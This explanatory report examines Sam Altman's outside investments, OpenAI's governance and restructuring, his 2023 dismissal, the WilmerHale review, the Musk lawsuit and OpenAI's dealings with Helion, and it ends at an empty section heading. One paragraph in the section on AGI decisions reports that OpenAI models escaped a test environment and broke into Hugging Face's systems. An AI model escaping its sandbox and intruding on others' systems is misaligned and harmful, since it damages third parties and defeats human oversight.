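# Sam Altman's outside investments, possible OpenAI equity and his oversight of AGI

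## OpenAI's structure, Altman's wealth and what counts as a conflict of interest

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and sits on the board that governs it. OpenAI is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman holds no OpenAI shares directly. Most of his fortune is in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. His critics argue that these stakes, and what they regard as his poor disclosure of them, make his judgement unreliable in a job where he helps decide how AGI arrives. OpenAI's board has replied that Altman disclosed his interests and recused himself when he should have.

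### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to help scale up its research, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn returns up to a ceiling, and everything above the ceiling belonged to the nonprofit, which also managed the subsidiary directly. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes Altman as telling the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property did not extend to them.

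The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 ended both the profit caps and the special treatment of AGI. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a company with ordinary shares whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and received 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. By the end of 2025 the Foundation's interest was worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

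The Foundation controls the corporation through a special class of stock, Class N, even though its 26 per cent holding would not normally give it control. Class N stock carries the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors and a right to remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state chose not to oppose the restructuring, sets out these terms. Because of them, Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, could announce in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit".

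Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring and whose authors include a former OpenAI employee, is more guarded about that control. Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The larger difficulty is that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board. The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Altman sits on both boards and is the only member of management on either. One condition of the restructuring, also listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), was that a second director had to leave the corporation's board, or join only the Foundation's, within a year. OpenAI had not named that person by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed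 its compliance, and the two directors it had added in July joined both boards.

These people owe their loyalty to the mission and the public as directors of the Foundation, but they must also attend to investors as directors of the corporation. All but one of the directors who have to judge Altman's outside interests on the mission's behalf also rely on him to make the business succeed.

### Who takes the decisions about AGI

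Oversight of AGI covers several kinds of decisions: how fast to build larger models and buy the computing power for them, when to release a model, and how much to spend on making it safe. Different people at OpenAI make these decisions, under different rules.

The Foundation has the most control over model releases. Management prepares a model for release, but the Safety and Security Committee can require changes or halt the release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and the memorandum expressly bars them from weighing stockholders' financial interests. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

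No comparable rule governs the pace of growth. Outside safety and security, the corporation's directors may weigh profit against the mission. A multibillion-dollar order for chips or electricity looks like a business decision, but it might also be a safety decision, since more computing power makes models more capable. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has any say over such orders. The corporation also controls spending on safety research. Taylor testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and the campaigners found no public sign that the Foundation had its own staff to check that work.

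Many important decisions never reach the board. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and had advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not public whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings. A chief executive can shape decisions of this kind without voting on them, through the people he hires, the deadlines he sets and the information he passes to the board.

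### Altman's pay and holdings

OpenAI paid Altman $76,001 in 2023 and $73,546 in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Received $76,001 in Pay Last Year, Filing Shows* (2024). He has described his pay as "whatever the minimum for health insurance is". He has no direct equity in OpenAI, unlike his closest colleague, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who disclosed in court in 2026 that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

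Altman made his money by investing early in startups. According to Fortune (2025), he put $100,000 into Airbnb in 2008 and another $100,000 into Uber. Between 2011 and 2019 he worked at Y Combinator, an investment programme for new companies, where he saw many more startups up close. His stake in the discussion site Reddit was worth more than $600 million when it went public in 2024. Forbes estimates his net worth at $4 billion. He made some of these investments before he ran OpenAI and some while running it.

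An executive who owns shares in his employer loses money when the employer overpays a supplier. Altman has no direct shares in OpenAI, so when he owns part of a supplier, his direct financial interest is entirely on the supplier's side. He may have other reasons to want a good deal for OpenAI, such as his reputation. But his lack of equity removes one of the usual incentives to keep OpenAI from overpaying, even though his defenders can cite it as proof that he is not motivated by money.

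### Conflict of interest, self-dealing, disclosure and recusal

Suppose the head of a school owns half of a bakery, and the school needs a firm to supply lunches. The head has a conflict of interest once the bakery is a possible supplier, because a private interest could sway a decision made for the school. Nobody has done anything wrong yet, and the bakery may well offer the best lunches at the lowest price. Disclosure means telling the school's governors about the bakery before they choose. Recusal means leaving the choice to others. If the head steers the contract to the bakery at twice the going rate, that is self-dealing, which means using a position of trust to benefit oneself at the organisation's expense. Self-dealing is misconduct, and showing that someone has a conflict of interest does not prove it.

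OpenAI's agreement with California contains a similar test. The corporation's independent directors, who must form a majority, may have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment", even if it has not yet done so. As an executive, Altman cannot count as independent, so he cannot sit on the committees that handle audit and risk, pay, and nominations. OpenAI also promised "robust" conflict-of-interest policies for the whole enterprise, but it has not made the details public, so outsiders have no written standard for judging what Altman did.

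Altman has used the word "recusal" for two quite different arrangements. Testifying in May 2026, he said of a 2024 power agreement with Helion Energy, a fusion company he part-owns, that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. Counsel then pressed him about leading OpenAI's negotiations with Reddit that same year. Altman replied that other people had been in the room with him and that the board was to approve any final terms, which he called a "standard corporate recusal". An executive who negotiates with a company he part-owns and then sends the contract to the board for approval has not recused himself in the ordinary sense. The board can reject the terms it is shown, but it did not hear what other terms were possible.

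### How a stake could affect Altman's judgement

The most familiar worry is that Altman might favour a supplier he partly owns when OpenAI awards a contract, or accept a worse price from it. The usual remedies suit this problem well. The board can learn of the stake, keep Altman out of the talks and compare the offer with others. Any harm would be mostly financial. OpenAI would pay too much for electricity or chips, which is bad for the Foundation and for investors but has no obvious bearing on whether a model is safe to release.

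A stake could also reward speed. If AI companies grow faster, they need more electricity and chips, and companies that sell these become more valuable whether or not OpenAI is a customer. An owner of such companies would then gain from a decision to scale up quickly even if he recused himself from every contract. Altman could hardly recuse himself from decisions about the pace of growth, which are central to a chief executive's job. This is an inference from the kinds of company he owns. Not For Private Gain makes a parallel argument about the Foundation, which will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The campaigners fear that the extra shares could bias the safety committee towards speed where caution would serve the public better. They do not apply the argument to Altman's portfolio. That would require showing that OpenAI's choices affect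 the value of his holdings enough to matter to a man who is already a billionaire and has plenty of other motives for wanting OpenAI to grow.

Concealing a financial interest would do a different kind of damage. A board can order a recusal only for an interest it knows about. OpenAI's outside directors are part-time and depend on management for much of what they know, about safety tests as well as contracts. If they found that Altman had hidden a financial interest, even a small one, they would have reason to doubt his other reports. Of the possible harms, this one would affect oversight of AGI most directly, because it would make it harder for the board to stop a dangerous release. It depends entirely on what Altman told the board and when, a recurring question in accounts of his brief dismissal in November 2023.

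### Musk v. Altman

Much of the evidence about Altman's holdings became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board three years after its founding. Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, later adding Microsoft as a defendant. He alleged unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that the defendants had diverted a charity's assets to another purpose. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to charity, remove Altman and end the for-profit structure. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to always remain a nonprofit, and that Musk, who launched the rival company xAI in 2023, was trying to hold back a competitor he had failed to control.

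Altman's investments came up at the trial as part of a broader allegation of self-dealing. On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had held stakes, with the value of those stakes at 31 December 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists the three largest as $1.7 billion in Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing. The other companies were the chip maker Cerebras, the device maker Humane, Software Applications, Lattice, Formation Bio and Reddit, where Altman had sold his stake by the end of 2025.

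Helion accounts for about two thirds of the combined value of the three largest stakes, so any argument about Altman's financial motives is largely about Helion. The size of a contract can be a poor guide to his financial interest in it. Cerebras's computing deal with OpenAI was worth $10 billion, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his estimated fortune. The list establishes that conflicts of interest existed, but not that OpenAI paid too much or that Altman influenced the terms, which a charge of self-dealing has to prove. Altman denies the charge and told the court that he had recused himself from key discussions.

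OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed, is weak evidence that he has no conflicts of interest. In it, the nonprofit answered "No" to questions about business transactions with its officers or with companies in which they held 35 per cent or more. But those questions concern the nonprofit itself, while the commercial business sits in its subsidiaries, and they exclude smaller stakes. Even Altman's stake in Helion may fall below the threshold, since $1.7 billion of a company that private investors have valued at $5.4 billion is a little under a third.

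At about the same time, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share offerings, to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before it sold shares to the public. A House of Representatives committee asked Altman how OpenAI prevents conflicts of interest. These requests show that officials found the questions serious, but they are not findings against him.

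The trial ended without a ruling on whether Altman had enriched himself improperly. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors had answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. A ruling on the merits might not have settled the matter either, since Musk's case was mainly about OpenAI's change from charity to business, with Altman's contracts as supporting evidence. The trial did produce sworn testimony and a list of holdings that anyone can examine.

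Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The trial judge, Gonzalez Rogers, thought his prospects looked poor because whether he sued too late is a question of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. As of early December 2026, there was no reliable report that Musk had filed the appeal or that the court had ruled.

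## The OpenAI Startup Fund, the 2023 dismissal and the WilmerHale review

A former OpenAI director has accused Altman of failing to tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. That board dismissed him in November 2023 for a lack of candour. The fund is small compared with Altman's stake in Helion, and it was not among the nine companies that Musk's lawyer listed in court in May 2026.

### How the fund worked

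OpenAI launched the fund in late 2021 to invest in young AI companies. By May 2023 investors had promised it $175 million, and it had backed the video editor Descript and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Altman was the fund's legal owner, and neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned it, according to Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024). He had once called it a "corporate venture fund", a term that normally describes a fund owned by the company it is named after. The money came from outside investors, including Microsoft, and OpenAI itself invested nothing, according to a Reuters article that NDTV carried.

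Most venture funds are partnerships in which limited partners supply the money and have little say in how the fund uses it. A general partner picks the investments and runs the fund, usually in return for a yearly fee and a share of the profits, often about a fifth. Altman controlled the Startup Fund's general partner, raised the money and made the investment decisions. In a May 2023 notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the fund named him as the general partner's manager and reported $175 million from 14 investors, according to Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a newsletter article on the fund's governance.

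On the usual terms, this position could have been lucrative. The fund reported gross assets of $325 million in 2023, as Critical Playground noted, and investors had committed $175 million. If the whole difference were profit, a general partner entitled to a fifth of it would have been owed about $30 million. There is no evidence that Altman had any such entitlement. Massa and Galpotthawela (2024), in *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune*, reported that regulatory filings showed him owning more than 75 per cent of the fund. An OpenAI spokesman, Steve Sharpe, told them that Altman had not invested his own money and would not profit from the fund's gains. The filings and Sharpe's statement can both be true, since a trustee, for example, holds legal title to property whose income goes to somebody else. Only the fund's internal agreements could show whether Altman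 had that kind of arrangement.

Controlling the fund was valuable apart from any profit, because whoever ran it decided which startups received money and a connection to OpenAI. Altman's control also put those decisions outside the structure through which the nonprofit supervised everything else. The New York Times, as quoted by Nongaap, reported that some directors had worried that Altman was using the fund to "skirt accountability" to the nonprofit. Axios noted that if Altman had stayed dismissed in 2023, he might have kept a fund that carried OpenAI's name and held its partners' money. Axios asked OpenAI whether any contract would have prevented this and got no answer.

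An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start quickly and that, given its unusual structure, the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". The spokesperson added that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary, but that OpenAI had to establish a new board before it could change the fund. This is a plausible explanation of how the arrangement began, but a less convincing one of why it lasted more than two years, since OpenAI had a settled board for most of that time.

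Altman gave up control six weeks after the Axios article. In an SEC filing dated 29 March 2024, the fund recorded that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner there since 2021 who had led its investments in Harvey and in Speak, a language-learning app. In a statement that Quartz reproduced, OpenAI repeated that the original set-up was temporary and had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". OpenAI may have begun moving the fund's business away from Altman before the Axios article, though only after his dismissal had drawn attention to how the company was governed. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) record for a sister vehicle, OpenAI Startup Fund SPV I, dates from 2 February, and Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous compilation of filings, names Hathaway as the signatory.

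### The dismissal and the directors' later accounts

On 17 November 2023 the board announced that it had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with its members, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", as Fortune (2023) reported. The directors gave no examples and did not mention his investments. Brockman resigned in protest, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within a week. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

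Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University, was one of the three who left. She gave a much fuller account on a podcast, The TED AI Show, in May 2024. Fox Business' *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was ousted last November* quotes her as saying that for years Altman had made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She gave several examples:

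- The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned the Startup Fund, while he regularly described himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- On multiple occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so that they could not judge how well those processes worked.

Toner also accused Altman of lying to other directors to try to remove her from the board. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported a milder version, in which directors concluded that Altman had left one of them with the misleading impression that another wanted Toner to go. Toner conceded that any single incident could be explained away, but she based her case on the pattern.

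The ownership of the fund was one complaint among several. Toner accused Altman of withholding a fact, and did not claim that he had taken money from the fund. OpenAI's statements about the fund deal with money. If Altman had no right to the profits, he may have been truthful about his finances and still have left the board unaware of an arrangement it should have supervised. As chief executive, he was responsible for telling the directors. Any of them could have looked up the public SEC notice that named him as manager, but directors have little reason to search government filings for the owner of a fund that carries their company's name.

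OpenAI's replies so far have not addressed Toner's statement that the board did not know. *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) quotes the company as "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues" and as citing the conclusions of the WilmerHale review, which do not mention the fund. The lack of a direct answer makes Toner's statement more credible, though it remains one former director's recollection.

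Two days before the podcast appeared, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, published a joint essay in The Economist. They stood by the dismissal, citing the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission", according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They also argued that later events, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, boded ill for OpenAI's self-governance, and concluded that AI companies need outside regulation.

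The evidence at Musk's trial in 2026 had a similar emphasis. The Ringer (2026) reported that Toner described Altman's "habit of putting words in other people's mouths" and McCauley spoke of "a toxic culture of lying". When a lawyer asked Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time, then answered "Not always". She testified that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, who voted for the dismissal and soon regretted it, said he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader. Reuters, in The Standard, reported this testimony and that of Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official who said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s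 trustworthiness* (2026) reports that internal memos by Sutskever and others led some directors to conclude that Altman held a position of trust over the future of humanity and could not be trusted with it.

In April 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the directors had been troubled by how little they knew about Altman's holdings, and that without proper disclosure they found it "impossible to understand" how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. This concern goes well beyond the Startup Fund, and it would explain why a board might worry about his investments even without evidence of a bad contract. The report does not show that the investments were the main reason for the dismissal. The board did not mention them in 2023, and Toner's examples in 2024 mostly concerned other things.

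Altman accepts that trust had broken down but denies dishonesty. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also doubted that a lack of candour was the directors' full reason for dismissing him, since "they asked me to come back the next morning", as the Daily Journal reported. That invitation is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the directors were by then facing the possible collapse of the company and could have wanted him back while still believing everything they had said about him.

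### The WilmerHale review

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined OpenAI's board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. The new board's first task was to find out what had happened, so the two men formed a committee, interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale in December 2023, as OpenAI (2023) announced. Taylor and Summers had not taken part in the dismissal, but they were responsible for a company that had almost lost its workforce over it, and a finding against Altman would have reopened the crisis.

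WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. The committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire him, and Altman rejoined the board the same day.

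WilmerHale's verdict was more qualified than OpenAI's expression of "full confidence" in Altman suggests. The firm concluded that the public statement of 17 November had "accurately recounted" the old board's decision and reasons, which means the directors did dismiss Altman because they believed he had not been candid. The summary contains no finding on whether they were right. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" does not clear him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls far short of requiring dismissal. Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024).

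In its later replies, OpenAI has relied most on another passage of the summary. WilmerHale found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors, customers and partners. That list does not include Altman's own finances or his statements to the board, and the summary does not mention his investments or the Startup Fund. WilmerHale may have examined them and found nothing wrong, or may have treated them as a side issue, but the summary does not show which.

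The passage is also compatible with Toner's complaint about safety, although OpenAI cited it against her. She said that Altman had misinformed the directors about the company's safety procedures, not that the board dismissed him because a product was dangerous. A board can stop trusting what its chief executive says about safety without believing that any particular model is unsafe.

WilmerHale apparently produced nothing in writing and briefed only Taylor and Summers, orally. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in The New Yorker in April 2026, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of their article. Early coverage, including OODA Loop's, had assumed that OpenAI was withholding a written report. Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. Investigators did not at first contact some key figures, and they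 seemed to be looking for clear criminality, although the dismissal had been about integrity.

Companies often prefer oral briefings because an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain a written report, so the use of briefings is not suspicious in itself. Musk sued OpenAI about a week before the review ended. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings but no written report. Taylor and Summers have defended the inquiry as thorough, citing the number of interviews and documents and the "ample input" that Toner and McCauley provided. This does not answer the criticism about scope, because an inquiry looking for a crime can review 30,000 documents without deciding whether a chief executive misled his directors. If no written report exists, later directors can judge Altman's candour only from the published summary and their colleagues' memories.

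### New rules and the board's defence of Altman

When it published the summary, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and additional board committees. It also added three directors with experience of running or advising large organisations. OpenAI's nonprofit counted eight of its nine directors as independent in its tax return for 2024. According to the Wall Street Journal, one of the new committees was an audit committee that would review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. This was an improvement on the earlier board, which, by Toner's account, had not known who owned the Startup Fund, but it is hard to say how much of an improvement because OpenAI did not disclose how the committee works.

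Taylor and Summers answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist within days of their essay. They rejected its account of events and wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They also played down the launch of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released as a research project using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair reply to one of Toner's examples, since hardly anyone foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become. They partly agreed with Toner and McCauley on regulation.

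In December 2023, a month after the dismissal, an OpenAI spokeswoman told Fortune (2023) that Altman "maintains transparency with the board about his occasional investments" and follows a process for managing potential conflicts. Taylor gave the most specific evidence for this at the trial in May 2026, when he testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts and had sent a note detailing them before the board tightened its policy.

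Taylor is a good witness to what Altman told the board after his return, but he can say little about what the earlier directors heard, because he joined only after they had dismissed Altman. His testimony and Toner's could both be accurate. Altman had just lost his job over a lack of candour, so he had good reason to be careful with the next board, and the new directors knew to ask about his investments. The record since 2023 therefore supports the view that Altman discloses his interests when a board insists on it, but it is much weaker evidence that he would do so unprompted.

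### The House committee's request

On 8 May 2026, while the trial was under way, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about "potential conflicts of interest" at nonprofits that invest in startups. Comer asked whether executives were using charitable money to raise the value of companies in which they held stakes. The letter (House Oversight Committee, 2026) cites a proposal that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. It also cites trial evidence that Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. These holdings matter for supervision as well as for money because they give Brockman a personal interest in how some of Altman's investments turn out.

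Comer asked for a briefing from the officer who oversees the audit committee's work on conflicts. He also requested all documents since 2015 about that committee and OpenAI's past and present conflict-of-interest policies, and set a deadline of 22 May. Wieder reported the request for the Los Angeles Times (*Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*), and OpenAI did not immediately comment. Wieder wrote that the audit committee had investigated Altman's conflicts and kept its findings secret. The letter supports only the narrower claim that OpenAI set up a committee to review such conflicts and did not disclose the details.

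The older policies may be more informative than the committee's papers because they would show what OpenAI required of its chief executive between 2021 and 2023. If Altman did not tell the board that he owned the Startup Fund, the policies would show whether he broke a written rule.

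## Helion, Oklo and other companies in which Altman had a stake

OpenAI's earlier directors may not have known who owned the Startup Fund, but they knew that Altman had money in Helion Energy. Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board from 2020 to 2023, testified at Musk's trial that Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote on a proposal to buy power from it (Local News Matters, 2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and has worked for three of his companies, so she had little reason to help Altman. Her testimony is good evidence that he disclosed at least one major interest before the board tightened its rules. It is harder to determine how much influence he kept over Helion deals from which he had recused himself.

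### From investor to proposed supplier

Helion, based in Washington state, wants to build power plants that run on nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. Nobody has yet made electricity this way on a commercial scale. Altman recruited Helion into Y Combinator and became its chairman in 2015. In 2021 he supplied $375 million of the $500 million that Helion raised, according to GeekWire, a technology site. His stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025, or about 31 per cent of Helion's $5.4 billion valuation.

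Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, Reuters reported. Zilis thought the idea was "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", unlike anything else the board had considered. She listed it among the incidents that made her worry about Altman's candour. But he had disclosed his interest, so her objection is really to his commercial judgement.

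Other companies also showed confidence in Helion. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028 and to develop a 500-megawatt plant with the steelmaker Nucor, as Mathur noted for Reuters. Microsoft's decision is not fully independent evidence of Helion's prospects, because Microsoft was already OpenAI's closest partner, but Nucor had no obvious reason to please Altman.

Helion and OpenAI signed their first agreement in 2024. Altman described it as "a way for us to have the opportunity" to buy power in the future. When he testified on 12 May 2026, OpenAI had not bought or received any electricity from Helion. The agreement therefore had no visible cost to OpenAI, but it may have helped Helion, which has no revenue and needs to persuade investors that it will have customers.

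Altman also sought money for Helion from OpenAI's own backers. He asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to join Helion's January 2025 funding round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* (2026). Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. There is no evidence that either investment depended on the other. But the OpenAI negotiations gave SoftBank a reason to keep Altman happy that was unrelated to fusion. Altman could not have removed that reason by recusing himself at OpenAI, because OpenAI was not a party to the Helion deal.

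### The $500 million proposal

By early 2026 Helion had fallen behind on its promises and was running low on cash. It hoped to raise $1 billion, and Altman proposed that OpenAI provide about half at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported the proposal in April, and Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarizes it in detail.

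A funding round sets a price for all of a company's shares, including those that nobody sells. At $35 billion, OpenAI's $500 million would have bought about 1.4 per cent of Helion. The same price would have raised the value of Altman's 31 per cent from $1.65 billion to roughly $10.7 billion, before allowing for the new shares that would have reduced his percentage. If the $35 billion included the $1 billion of new money, his stake would have been worth about $10.4 billion. Either way, Altman would have gained around $9 billion on paper.

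That gain would not have come out of OpenAI's accounts, and Altman could not easily have sold his shares at the new price, but he might have borrowed against them. He has pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line, which he uses to invest in other companies. It is not public whether the pledged shares include any in Helion.

OpenAI risked overpaying for Helion shares. In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, less than half of what Altman had proposed. At the June valuation, a 1.4 per cent stake would have been worth about $220 million. This suggests that OpenAI could have paid more than twice what other investors thought the shares were worth, although an investment by OpenAI might itself have made Helion more valuable.

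OpenAI turned the investment down. Employees who reviewed it doubted that Helion's technology would work, and Altman had recused himself from the formal decision. This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's safeguards can stop a deal its chief executive wants. But according to the same reporting, some employees stayed out of an internal channel set up to discuss the investment because they feared their messages would later surface in court. That is a weakness in the safeguards, because a recusal works only if the people left to decide hear honest doubts from those who understand the deal.

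### The right to buy 50 gigawatts

OpenAI made a separate agreement with Helion that gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Altman testified that he knew of a second agreement, made in March 2026, but did not know its details.

Helion would struggle to deliver anything close to 50 gigawatts. Its first commercial plant, Orion, is supposed to produce at least 50 megawatts, so it would take a thousand plants that size. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported from an executive's remarks that Orion will not reach full power before 2029 or 2030. Helion once expected its prototype, Polaris, to produce more electricity than it consumed as soon as 2024. It now aims only to show that Polaris can turn some fusion energy into electricity.

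Two physicists have also questioned the design. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris would probably not release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel's ions would probably not stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's approach requires. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy more efficiently than older estimates assume, and before the ions cool. If the critics are right, Altman vouched for a technology that will not work, though the $375 million of his own money he had put into it suggests that he believed in it.

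The right to buy power does not oblige OpenAI to buy any, so OpenAI may have risked very little. Helion has nevertheless cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. Such an agreement can cost OpenAI almost nothing and still be worth a great deal to Altman, because it makes Helion's shares easier to sell at a high price. The agreement would be self-dealing only if Altman used his position to obtain it and OpenAI gave up something of value, such as a large fee or a better offer from another supplier. The terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI gave up anything of value.

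Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he did so to let Helion and OpenAI explore future partnerships. His resignation meant that he no longer owed duties to both the buyer and the seller, but it did not reduce his financial interest, since he kept his shares.

Those shares soon rose sharply in value when Thrive Capital, an important investor in OpenAI, led the June round at a valuation of $15.5 billion, nearly three times Helion's previous one. The same calculation as before puts Altman's stake at about $4.6 billion after dilution. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese summary of a later Wall Street Journal investigation, gives a more cautious figure of at least $4.1 billion. Even that is more than Forbes's estimate of his whole fortune a month earlier, which was $4 billion. Thrive's links to OpenAI and Altman make the price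 less than fully independent, although investors with no such obvious ties also took part, including Ford's executive chair, Bill Ford. Helion added another $35 million in September (Stiffler, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*, 2026).

### What Altman's recusal covered

When Musk's lawyer asked Altman what his recusal from Helion deals meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Those are the last steps in a deal, after someone has decided that OpenAI should consider Helion, made the case for it and asked employees to spend time on it. Altman himself made that initial decision and the case for Helion in late 2022, and he also proposed the 2026 investment.

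The employees who assess such a proposal ultimately work for Altman, and they know that he owns a third of Helion and wants the deal to happen. His abstaining from the final decision does not remove that pressure. He also acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes on securing energy and computing power, and he did this work while he was Helion's chairman. Even if he never discussed Helion's terms, he helped to decide how much electricity OpenAI would need and what kind of supplier it should look for.

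Altman's defenders can reasonably reply that a chief executive who knows of a promising energy company would be failing OpenAI if he kept quiet about it. The directors also knew about his stake when they heard his recommendation, and were free to discount it. OpenAI's refusal to invest in 2026 shows that a proposal from Altman does not guarantee an investment.

OpenAI could still benefit from Altman's knowledge under a stricter rule. He would tell the board about Helion once, in writing, then hand the matter to people who do not report to him, and they would compare Helion with other suppliers. OpenAI has not published enough about its procedures to show whether it does anything similar. Based on what is known, Altman's account of his recusal is accurate but leaves out the stages at which he had the most influence.

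Mathur linked Helion's June funding round to surging demand for electricity from AI data centres, so Altman's largest known holding gains from rapid growth in AI. No testimony at the trial showed that he had expanded OpenAI's plans to benefit that holding.

### Greg Brockman's ties to Altman

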